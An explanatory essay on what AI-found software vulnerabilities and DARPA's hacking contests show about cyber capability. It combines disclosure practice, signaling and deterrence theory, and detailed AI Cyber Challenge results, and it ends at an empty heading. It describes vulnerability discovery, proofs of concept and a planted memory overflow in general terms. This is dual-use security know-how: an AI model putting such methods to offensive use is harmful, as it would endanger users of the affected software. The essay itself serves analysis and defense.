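# AI-Found Software Vulnerabilities and Public Hacking Contests as Evidence of Cyber Capability

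## What a disclosed vulnerability can prove, and what disclosing it costs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities to get them repaired, and spies and criminals look for them to break in. AI systems now look for them too. When a company announces that its AI system has found previously unknown flaws in a widely used program, it is making a claim about how well the system can hack. Outsiders can check that claim more easily than most claims about AI, because they can usually get the program and test it themselves. Public hacking contests, such as the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, produce similar evidence under conditions the organizers control.

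Governments, customers and competitors all have reason to study this evidence. The skill used to find flaws for repair can also find them for attack, so a disclosed flaw is evidence of what its finder could do to an enemy. How strong that evidence is depends on what the finder has shown and what the finder gave up by showing it.

### One invented flaw, from discovery to patch

Quire is fictional open-source software that unpacks compressed documents for email programs and office suites. Every file it opens starts with a number for the amount of data that follows, which Quire uses without checking. If the number is wrong, Quire writes data past the end of the memory it reserved, overwriting whatever the program had stored there.

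An AI system reads Quire's code and flags the function responsible. This is only a candidate finding, a possible vulnerability that no person or test has confirmed. It may well be wrong, because some other part of the program might reject bad files before they reach that function. To test it, the finder builds a small file with a false number in it and opens it in Quire. Quire crashes. The file is now a proof of concept, an input or program that shows a vulnerability to be real. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, for instance to run an attacker's commands on the computer of whoever opens the file. Getting from a crash to an exploit can take much more work, and with some flaws nobody ever manages it. The flaw is a zero-day as long as Quire's maintainers, the people responsible for the code and its fixes, do not know about it.

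Most security researchers who find a zero-day practice coordinated disclosure instead of keeping the flaw, using it or selling it. They report it privately to the maintainer and publish the details after a fix or a deadline. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the report usually goes straight to the vendor, through a bug bounty program, which pays for reports, or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. The finder commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. Quire's maintainers open the reported file and see the crash. They add a line of code that compares the stated number with the space available, and when they open the file again, Quire rejects it. They then release the corrected version, called a patch. An organization authorized by the CVE Program gives the flaw a CVE record, an entry with a unique number in the public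 catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the products affected, and the finder publishes the details.

Anyone who doubts the claim can now download the old and new versions and open the file in both. If only the old version crashes, the flaw was real and the patch removed it. The test does not show how the flaw was found. The AI system may have done everything, or an engineer may have pointed it at the right function. It may have produced 400 wrong candidates before the right one, and the search may have cost $50 or $50,000.

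### Capabilities that spoil when shown

Before the disclosure, a finder with a working exploit could have broken into the computers of people who open documents with Quire. Afterwards, the exploit works on fewer computers as users install the patch. The exploit was a perishable capability, meaning one that loses value once revealed because the other side can remove the weakness it relies on.

Before AI systems were involved, military strategists were already debating perishable capabilities, which may stop working altogether once an opponent learns of them. Most weapons are not perishable in this sense. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a tank still works after the enemy has read about it. A missile test or a parade can therefore impress an opponent with little military loss. In the 1960s, by contrast, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet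 ballistic missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. A government in this position deters nobody by staying silent. The opponent will probably not believe a boast without proof, but proof would show the opponent what to fix.

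Martin Libicki, an American scholar of cyber conflict, applied the point to hacking in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013), a study for the Pentagon. He argued that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of the reprisals they face, and that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate. Demonstrating a specific one prompts the target to look for the flaw, or for a way around it. Harris (2013), in *Hacking for Changing Could Revealing Cyber Capabilities Prevent Cyber War*, quotes him on the most obvious demonstration, which is to break into an enemy's system, leave a calling card and hope that word reaches the national leadership. Even that falls short, because breaking into a system doesn't show that the attacker can make it fail.

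Three years later, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) proposed in *Swaggering in Cyberspace* to turn the problem into an advantage. In their scenario, a state that wants another to change a policy attacks nothing. Instead, it sends the other state's leaders a private message containing the demand and notice of a zero-day in their own systems, perhaps with directions to the faulty code. "Burning" the flaw in this way gives the target an idea of the quality of the remaining arsenal. It also shows that the sender cares about the outcome, because it gives up something that took time, effort and skill to prepare. The sender can choose which flaw to burn, and revealing one that could cut power and water to a region's cities sends a stronger signal than revealing one that could block access to a database. Because the message is private, the target can give way without public humiliation.

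Neuman and Poznansky list several risks. Cyber weapons may share a means of access, so burning one may burn others. The target may misread the message. The threatened harm is also limited, since no country gives up territory to avoid a blackout. Their argument does answer the simplest version of Libicki's objection, because the threat rests on the weapons held back and the burned one is only a sample. But they are too confident about what the sample shows. They write that the target can be "reasonably sure" that the remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the revealed one, yet a state with only one good zero-day could burn it in the hope that the target would conclude this. For the inference to hold, something has to stop weak states from bluffing in this way.

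In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018), Libicki argues that a country with a missile can hit any target in range, but a country that is good at hacking in general may have no way into a particular system, and cannot fully know whether it has one until its people have penetrated that system. The threatened country is just as uncertain. Libicki thinks this favors the aggressor, because leaders tempted to aggression tend to be optimistic and can tell themselves that the threatened cyberattack will fail or do little harm. Of two threats with the same expected damage, he expects the more predictable one to deter more. Disclosing a flaw in one system does little to reduce this uncertainty about the others.

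Jason Healey of Columbia University argues in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* (2023) that a vulnerability can remain useful to attackers long after it is disclosed, because people patch slowly. He is responding to Erica Borghard and Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote in Good Authority that revealing a cyber capability can render it inert. Nearly a year after the discovery of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool used on billions of devices, at least a quarter of downloads of the tool were still of vulnerable versions. EternalBlue, the vulnerability behind the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, was still used by the most detected ransomware two years later, with over a million machines exposed. In a RAND analysis that Healey cites, 66 percent of 5.2 million exploitation attempts used vulnerabilities at least five years old. He also cites the firm Kenna Security, which found that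 defenders gain the advantage a week or two after a patch appears, hold it for six or seven months, and then lose it to attackers who target machines that are still unpatched.

These figures describe computers in general, and Healey allows that the best-organized defenders can patch a narrow target quickly. A ministry that has just received a private warning is a very narrow target, though he thinks even days or weeks of exposure may be enough in a crisis. His evidence also complicates Neuman and Poznansky's argument that sacrificing a flaw helps convey the message. If a disclosed flaw keeps working for months, the state that disclosed it has sacrificed less than it appears to have.

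Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the adversary may fail to counter. The 2017 article gives one example of concealment and one of disclosure. CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command systems, was hard to replace and apparently easy to defeat, so the United States kept it secret. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration published its intercepts of Soviet air defense radio to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other means of listening, and the Soviets would have had to overhaul the communications of a large service that was resistant to change to block this one.

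A zero-day looks like a poor capability to reveal because it can be easy to fix, as Quire was with one added line of code. How much the owner loses by revealing it depends on what other access the owner has, and a state with many ways into the same network can give one up.

In *Article Review 145*, James Holmes of the Naval War College argues against Green and Long that a capability is the ability to do something, which is separate from the tool used to do it (Holmes 2020). A navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a great distance while hiding how the missile works. The same distinction applies to an AI system that finds software flaws. Once Quire is patched, that one finding loses its value, but the system is still just as able to find flaws elsewhere. Most observers want to measure this ability, and the finder can demonstrate it without explaining how the system works.

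### Talk, and what it costs to be believed

A government could try to avoid the trade-off by claiming a capability without showing any of it. President Biden did this when he said publicly that the United States had significant cyber capability, and that President Putin knew this but didn't know exactly what the capability was. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models such announcements. A defender has either a high or a low capability to retaliate, and only the defender knows which. It announces one or the other without giving anything up, and it cannot prove the claim. An attacker hears the announcement and decides whether to attack. The defender then gets unreliable evidence of whether the attack came from this attacker, and decides whether to strike back.

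The model has no equilibrium in which the defender always announces the truth. If attackers believed announcements, every weak defender would claim to be strong, and attackers would stop believing them. In some equilibria the announcement carries no information. In others it carries some, mixed with noise, and attacks are less frequent than they would be if attackers ignored it. In another, the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more often, partly because it then retaliates at the wrong moment less often and partly because it can draw the attack when it is strong. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn et al., 2022), the published version, keeps these last two results. Unproved claims about hacking power can therefore be informative, but listeners cannot simply believe them.

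A disclosed vulnerability gives the receiver two better reasons to believe a claim of capability. First, it is a costly signal, because a weaker party would have found the disclosure too expensive to copy. Second, it is checkable evidence, because the receiver can open the file and watch the program crash. This evidence would persuade even if the disclosure had cost the sender nothing. People tend to confuse the two reasons, but they fail under different conditions.

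The standard account of costly signals comes from the labor market, where an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works through an example with two groups of applicants, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs each member of the less productive group 1 and each member of the more productive group ½. The employer pays 2 to everyone who has at least some level y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive people skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must exceed 1. More productive people acquire it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education in the example teaches nobody anything. The sorting works because the signal costs less for more capable people. Without that difference, Spence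 observes, everyone invests in the same way and the signal distinguishes no one.

James Fearon brought the idea to international relations. Leaders can make a threat believable by tying their hands, so that their own public will punish them for backing down, or by sinking costs, as when they pay to mobilize troops. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he found that in the equilibria of his model leaders never bluff with either method and do better on average by tying hands. Disclosing a zero-day is a sunk cost, but unlike most sunk costs it also deprives the sender of a weapon.

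Spence's inequality carries over to vulnerabilities with a change of letters. Let k be the number of flaws a party discloses, c the cost of finding one, v the value given up on each by not keeping it, and B the gain from being thought strong. Disclosure separates strong finders from weak ones when

k(c_strong + v) < B < k(c_weak + v).

If the left half of the condition holds, a strong finder gains by disclosing, and if the right half holds, a weak finder who discloses to appear strong loses. All the numbers in the following table are invented.

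| Finder | Finding one flaw | Value given up per flaw | Disclosing 100 flaws | Gain B | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $1,000 | $2,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | +$700,000 |
| Weak | $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,200,000 |
| Weak, once finding gets cheaper | $5,000 | $2,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 | +$300,000 |

When each flaw costs the weak finder $20,000, it stays out, and anyone who sees 100 disclosed flaws can conclude that a strong finder produced them. At $5,000 a flaw, the weak finder also discloses 100 and makes $300,000 by passing as strong. Disclosing 100 flaws then no longer distinguishes the two finders, although the flaws are as real as before and the strong finder is no weaker. With these numbers, this happens once c_weak falls below $8,000. Receivers who notice will stop treating 100 flaws as a sign of strength and may require more. At $5,000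 a flaw, a requirement of anywhere from 143 to 333 disclosures separates the finders again, whereas 46 would have been enough at $20,000. But this range narrows as the two finders' costs converge, and if their costs are equal, no number of disclosures can separate them.

The gap between what strong and weak parties spend to find a flaw will probably narrow. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to ease the shortage of experts, which has been the main limit on strategic results in cyber operations. Once a weak party can rent the system that a strong party used, finding a flaw costs it roughly the rental price. A disclosure that distinguishes strong parties from weak ones one year may not do so the next, so what it signals depends on when the flaw was found.

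The value v appears on both sides of the condition, so a sacrifice that is equally painful for everyone does not by itself separate honest signalers from bluffers. It only makes signaling more painful for both. Neuman and Poznansky claim that only states with large and varied arsenals can bear to burn flaws. Their claim needs the further assumption, which seems plausible, that each flaw is worth less to a state that has plenty more. Rediscovery, the finding of the same vulnerability by a second, independent party, lowers v for everyone, because a secret that somebody else will report next month is not worth much now.

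The cost c is also hard to interpret, because it is the cost of getting a flaw by the cheapest available means, which can include hiring people. A company with a mediocre AI system and twenty excellent researchers could disclose 100 flaws and credit the AI. The disclosure would not establish anything about the AI, but it would still distinguish the company from those with neither such a system nor such researchers, which may be all that a worried government needs to know.

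### Evidence that anyone can test, and the meaning of silence

The crash in Quire does not depend on any of these costs. It is an example of what economists call a persuasion game, in which an interested party can show or withhold facts but cannot falsify them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one, but is kept from lying by product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever is withheld is very unfavorable. The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

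Sanford Grossman reached the same result at about the same time, and the reasoning behind it is called unraveling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 show their grades. The students who don't have an average of 2.9, so an employer will treat each of them as a 2.9. Those between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by showing their grades too. Once they do, the average among the rest falls to 2.45, and the students above that level show theirs. This continues until employers assume that any student who doesn't show a grade has the lowest one, 2.0.

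Applied to software, the argument is that a company able to show a thousand confirmed flaws would show them, so a company that boasts of its system and shows none probably has none. This presumption is useful, but it rests on two assumptions that hold less well for vulnerabilities.

One assumption is that disclosure is free. In the early 1980s, Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when it has a cost. Suppose that showing one's grades costs the equivalent of 0.2 grade points. In Smith's version of the model, the unraveling then stops at 2.4. Students below that stay silent, and an employer correctly infers that silent students average 2.2. If the cost is higher, stronger students stay silent too. For a state that would lose a way into an enemy's network with each disclosure, the cost may exceed any gain, in which case even the strongest states stay silent. Governments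 do keep undisclosed vulnerabilities for their own use, so their silence about a program is almost no evidence of how well they could break it.

The other assumption is that the receiver knows the sender has evidence to show. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their firms. In the one relevant to vulnerabilities, shareholders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from a manager who has no news. If one student in five has lost the transcript and cannot prove it, Smith's formula puts the cut-off at about 2.62. Students below it hide among those who lost their transcripts, and employers are right to treat everyone who shows no transcript as a 2.62 student. If half the students have lost their transcripts, the cut-off rises to about 2.83. Outsiders usually face the same uncertainty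 with software. A company that has reported no flaws in a web browser may have searched and failed, never searched, or found thirty flaws last week that the maintainers have not yet patched. Coordinated disclosure requires silence in the last case for weeks or months, although the company can publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from a document, and use it later to show that the document already existed and has not changed.

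A firm with strong results may also stay quiet because it is unsure how its audience will react. A customer who learns that a system finds hundreds of flaws may want to buy it, while a regulator may want to restrict it. *Silence is Safest*, by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a firm that dislikes risk and does not know which kind of audience it faces. Such a firm may disclose only middling results and withhold those at either extreme.

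Real audiences are less skeptical of silence than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had one player, the sender, see a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, while a second player, the receiver, tried to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers but withheld many of the lower ones, and when they said nothing, receivers guessed too high. Senders had correctly expected this, and they earned more by withholding low numbers. Receivers improved much faster when they learned the true number immediately after each round than when they did not. Readers of a company's announcement about its AI system get no immediate feedback on what it left out, so the experiment gives little reason to trust them to discount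 the announcement enough.

The two grounds for belief conflict here. The higher v is, the more impressive it is as a sacrifice to disclose a flaw, but the easier it also is to excuse those who stay silent.

### At least this much

A hundred confirmed flaws show that the finder, with whatever people, money and machines it used, could find at least a hundred flaws of that kind by that date. They don't show the most it could find, because it may be holding others back or may have stopped searching when it had enough to make its point. They also don't show its success rate, because it may publish its hits and keep quiet about its false alarms. The interested party in one version of Milgrom's model does the same, reporting what helps its case and withholding the rest.

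The minimum also applies only to the finder's ability to find flaws, not to the number of undisclosed flaws it still holds. Once users have installed the patches, those hundred flaws are of no use against them, and the receiver can't tell whether the finder has any others. The finder has shown that it can probably find more, but Neuman and Poznansky's target needs to know about the weapons still in the arsenal.

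Capability is different from resolve, the willingness to act. Neuman and Poznansky separate the two, since a target weighs both how much damage the other side can do and whether it will really do it. Checkable evidence bears only on the damage, and only in part, because a proof of concept may be far from an exploit and an exploit far from a failed power grid. Evidence of resolve has to come from what the discloser gives up. Borghard and Schneider regard most cyber operations as poor signals of resolve, because operations without large visible effects require little sacrifice. Disclosing a valuable zero-day avoids this objection if the zero-day really is scarce. If AI systems can produce replacements for a few thousand dollars each, the same disclosure shows impressive skill but very little resolve.

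Most of the finders that now publish AI-found vulnerabilities are companies, and a company that would never attack anyone gives up less by disclosing a flaw than a state does. Such a company would have no plan to use the flaw in Quire, so by reporting it the company forgoes at most the price a buyer would have paid, and it may collect a bounty and some goodwill. In the invented example, setting v to zero lowers the strong finder's bill from $300,000 to $100,000. Disclosure still distinguishes strong finders from weak ones as long as finding a flaw costs a weak finder more than $10,000, up from $8,000 before. The company's disclosure is then evidence of skill, but it is almost no evidence of restraint, because the company never meant to use the flaw. A company is more like a state when it sells findings to an intelligence service, or when its government can demand them before anyone else hears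 of them. The value given up then includes whatever that government would have done with the flaw.

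## DARPA's contests: the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has run two public contests for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Contest organizers who plant the flaws themselves can count the ones a system misses, which readers of a company's announcement cannot do.

The Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016. Its target programs were written solely for the contest and ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA had created for it. The competing systems received these programs as binaries, or machine code, without the source code. Each system had to find flaws, exploit them and patch its own copies. Common methods were fuzzing, which feeds a program vast numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash, and symbolic execution, which works out what input would lead a program to a chosen point in its code.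 The company ForAllSecure won with its system Mayhem. China began holding similar contests, the Robot Hacking Games, in 2017.

The Grand Challenge showed that machines could complete the whole cycle on their own. It gave little idea of how they would do on software people use, which is larger and messier. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team that won DARPA's later contest calls the 2016 architecture "contrived".

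### Real programs with planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA announced in 2023, used real open-source software and encouraged teams to use the language models that had appeared since the Cyber Grand Challenge. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. For the final, the organizers inserted vulnerabilities into copies of 24 projects, including the file-transfer tool curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox.

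*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the contest. Its authors had access to the contest's database and the code of all seven systems. They include organizers and members of three finalist teams, and the leader of the winning team, Taesoo Kim of Georgia Tech, directed the work, so they have some stake in how the contest is perceived.

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, describes the flaws planted in the program. For one, the organizers added code that copies a line of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space in memory, however long the line is. A system earned points for an input that crashed the altered curl, and more points for a patch that stopped the crash without breaking the rest of curl. It could earn the patch points without finding a crashing input itself.

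A proof of concept earned one or two points and a patch three to six, with faster submissions earning more. Systems could earn up to one point by judging whether warnings from other analysis tools were correct. They could also link a proof, a patch and a warning that concerned the same flaw. Correct links earned up to seven points, and wrong ones lost up to seven. To discourage guessing, the organizers reduced a system's points on each challenge according to r, the share of its submissions that were correct. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴. A system that was right half the time lost 6 percent of its points, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. Software maintainers would probably be less tolerant of a finder whose reports were wrong half the time.

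The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved commercial models and to get whatever they needed to build themselves, and the rules barred the teams from intervening. When a company announces that its AI found a vulnerability, it usually doesn't say whether an engineer pointed the system at the right function. In the final, nobody could have done so if DARPA enforced its rules, which outsiders have to take on trust.

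### Counting the misses

The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Forty-two teams had entered. The targets were altered copies of Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika, with 59 planted flaws in all. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 of the flaws (37 percent) and patched 15 (25 percent). The seven best teams each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems.

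One system also found a flaw that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, had not known that its system, Atlantis, would be tested on SQLite3, a widely used database engine. *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes how Atlantis found a place where SQLite3's own code tries to use a memory address that points to nothing, and wrote a patch. Google Project Zero (2024) says this find inspired Google to test its own system, Big Sleep, on SQLite.

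In the final, a year later, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. News reports and DARPA's own materials give the share found as either 77 or 86 percent because the count of planted flaws was revised. At the award ceremony DARPA counted 70, which gives the 77 percent on the slides that program manager Andrew Carney showed in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The competition administrator later determined that there had been only 63, which gives 86 percent. DARPA corrected its announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), but its podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), released six weeks after the final, still uses 70.

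The number found did not change, so the correction must have removed seven flaws that no team had found. This raised the success rate by nine points, though no system had done better. The rate depends on the organizers' count of the flaws, which was wrong at first. Zhang and colleagues have since listed all 63 by program and type. The corrected announcement also misstates the share patched, giving it as 68 percent of the vulnerabilities identified. The 43 patched flaws are 68 percent of all 63, but 80 percent of the 54 that the systems found.

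The 86 percent is also a joint result, which counts a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. Trail of Bits, a New York security company that finished second, found 28 vulnerabilities (Trail of Bits, 2025). Even if all 28 were planted, that is 44 percent of the 63 planted flaws. Team Atlanta did better. It scored 79.7 points for proofs, and each proof earned at most two points, so it must have had at least 40. These lower figures are more useful to a buyer who wants to know what one system would catch.

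The rise from 37 to 86 percent in a year is impressive, but the two rounds were different tests. The final had different programs and flaws, larger budgets, newer models and different rules. In the semifinal, a system had to prove for itself that a flaw existed before it could score for a patch, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery.

### What $152 bought

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and contrasted this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because, on Carney's slides, $152 is the cost of a successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models. At $152 each, that is about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of distinct flaws. Different teams solved the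 same challenges, and some repeats may also have counted. One team's system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

A bounty pays for one flaw that the vendor didn't know about. The same $359,000 comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, that DARPA reported. That overstates what one team would pay, because seven teams were duplicating each other's work. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and found 28 vulnerabilities, at roughly $1,400 each. This is still cheap compared with a skilled person's time, but none of these figures includes the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist had $2 million and a year.

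The average time to a patch was 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. This excludes the time a maintainer needs to decide whether a patch is correct, and many patches were wrong.

### What decided the ranking

The scores and rates of correct submissions below come from Carney's slides, and the spending from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Total spending | Of which models |
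|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | $103,300 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | $39,600 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | $31,800 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | $75,400 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | $57,800 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | $39,800 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | $7,800 | $600 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the gap in scores came from whether the systems kept running, so the table is not a reliable ranking of hacking ability. A Wireshark challenge in the third of seven phases needed about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, had been competitive until then but scored little in the later phases, most likely because their disks were full. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.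 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted its work, although only Team Atlanta earned more points for proofs. Even the winner's system failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

Team Atlanta wrote afterwards that the contest had demanded "extreme engineering reliability". On DARPA's podcast, Kim recalled that the team discovered a serious fault in its system six hours before the deadline and had to fix it at 5 a.m. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before losing 16 to the penalty for wrong submissions, and finished 8.7 points behind.

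A low score may therefore reflect a weak method or a crashed server, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which. They trust high scores more, since a system that scored well on part of the contest must have been able to do that part.

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the parts of each program that contained them. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. The test somewhat favored fuzzing because the researchers already knew which parts to fuzz. They also had two simple AI agents try to repair the flaws, given a working proof of each. One fixed 31 flaws and the other 33. They conclude that a system that applied such standard techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

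Together, the contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had received a recent change to the code and could concentrate on it. In others, an input could reach the flaw only by meeting a condition that random inputs almost never meet, such as containing a particular text pattern or correctly compressed data. A language model can read the code and write an input that meets the condition. But fuzzing, which predates language models, could find 34 flaws, including the other 32 of the 54 that the systems found.

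The AI systems were less reliable at fixing bugs than at finding them. Checking a patch, unlike checking a crash, takes someone who understands what the program is for. Zhang and colleagues had two experts examine patches from the simple agents that had passed every automatic test, and the experts rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Others treated only the symptom, for instance by capping how many times a loop could run without fixing the logic that made it run forever. The more accurate contest systems still got 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a later review of 630 AI-written patches, in which the error rate was 20 to 40 percent.

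### The real flaws

The target programs were copies of real ones, so the systems also found vulnerabilities that the organizers had not planted. DARPA announced 18 of these on the day of the awards, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs. Maintainers had already found and fixed one of them on their own. The systems supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs.

The count grew as people went through the results. Zhang and colleagues list 25 distinct real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics, a security firm brought in to check the findings before maintainers heard of them, reproduced 27. Some were not security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI warn users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so they don't count an input that only causes an exception as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz, a service that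 continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had already reported another, which the project hadn't yet fixed. Many of the 25 make a program run out of memory, which can take a service down but doesn't normally let an intruder in.

The finalists had more success afterwards. DARPA offered them another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. That is an average of $10,000 per vulnerability, well above the earlier figure of $152.

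The teams' own counts overlap with this total to an unknown extent, so they cannot be added to it. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team, lists 62 discoveries in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Woeste credits Team Atlanta with 25 discoveries in 16 projects, and 42-b3yond-6ug with 12 in or around the Linux kernel and 10 elsewhere. Theori turned its system into a commercial product, Xint, which has found flaws in the databases Postgres and MariaDB and in the kernel of Apple's operating systems. The confirmed cases are better evidence of usefulness than anything in the final, because people who had no stake in the contest accepted them. However, they don't show what share of the flaws in each project the systems found, because nobody knows how many were missed.

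### How natural the planted flaws were

The success rate on planted flaws predicts performance on real software only if planted and real flaws are about equally hard to find. Stenberg was unimpressed by the six planted in curl. Three were almost the same mistake, each in code for a communication protocol that the organizers had invented. He judged the flaws fairly straightforward and suspected that many current tools could find them. He had heard that the organizers planned to reintroduce real vulnerabilities from curl's past, and wondered why they had not. The likely reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a language model might have seen the old flaws in its training data, in which case the contest would have tested its memory.

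He was partly wrong about the difficulty. For two of those three near-identical mistakes, no system in the final produced a working proof. The mistakes are easy to spot in the code but harder to prove, because reaching them takes an input that has gone through several steps of scrambling or encryption, and the systems made errors along the way. Stenberg also suspected that the main obstacle was noise, since another AI tool had recently sent him more than 600 possible problems in the real curl.

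Other features made the planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. Thirty of the 63 were inside a marked change of between 163 and 1,407 lines, which narrowed the search. The organizers deliberately made some flaws in Wireshark, systemd and a third program easy to find, because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. A few flaws resembled deliberate back doors and carried a telltale label. Each flaw also had to cause a visible failure under test, which excluded many logic errors, where the program does the wrong thing without crashing.

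The systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws in the final, but that is too high an estimate of what they would catch in real code. A method from the 1970s known as error seeding gives a rough check. If a search finds s of S planted flaws and n natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the software contains about n × S/s natural flaws. With the figures from the final, that is 25 × 63/54, or about 29, which would leave only four real flaws undiscovered in all 24 projects. That is not believable, since one of the projects, Wireshark, has nearly five million lines of code. Natural flaws must therefore be harder to find than planted ones, probably much harder. The teams' experience supports this conclusion, since they had to modify their systems after the contest to hunt for real flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

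Planted flaws are still useful for comparing systems under equal conditions and for showing what all of them miss. Every contest system and both simple agents failed to patch the same seven Java flaws, most of them infinite loops, a gap that a list of successful disclosures would not have shown.

### Whose capability the contest showed

All seven teams rented language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits, and about 94 percent of the teams' spending on models during the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney's slides list the models each team used most, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which any customer could buy. Only one team ran an open model that it had trained further.

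Model spending follows the final ranking closely, with only the third and fourth teams out of order. This doesn't prove that spending more on models improved a team's rank, since a system that crashes on the third day also stops spending on models. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and spent just $1,100 on models, yet it came second in points for proofs. Trail of Bits finished second overall while avoiding the most expensive reasoning models, on the theory that a well-divided problem does not need them.

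Separating the models' contribution from the engineers' would require running the same systems with different models, or with none. Zhang and colleagues did not do this because of the cost. The result therefore reflects the combination of commercial models, established testing tools and teams of specialists who had two years to put them together. One of those specialists, Tyler Nighswander of Theori, had been on the winning team in the 2016 contest. A buyer who rents the same models without such people should expect weaker results.

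The winning team included Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, so the capability was not purely American either. The US government's own contribution was the money, the test and the rules. The contest does not show what US intelligence agencies can do, except that they could presumably do at least as well with tools that are now public.

### What publication gave away

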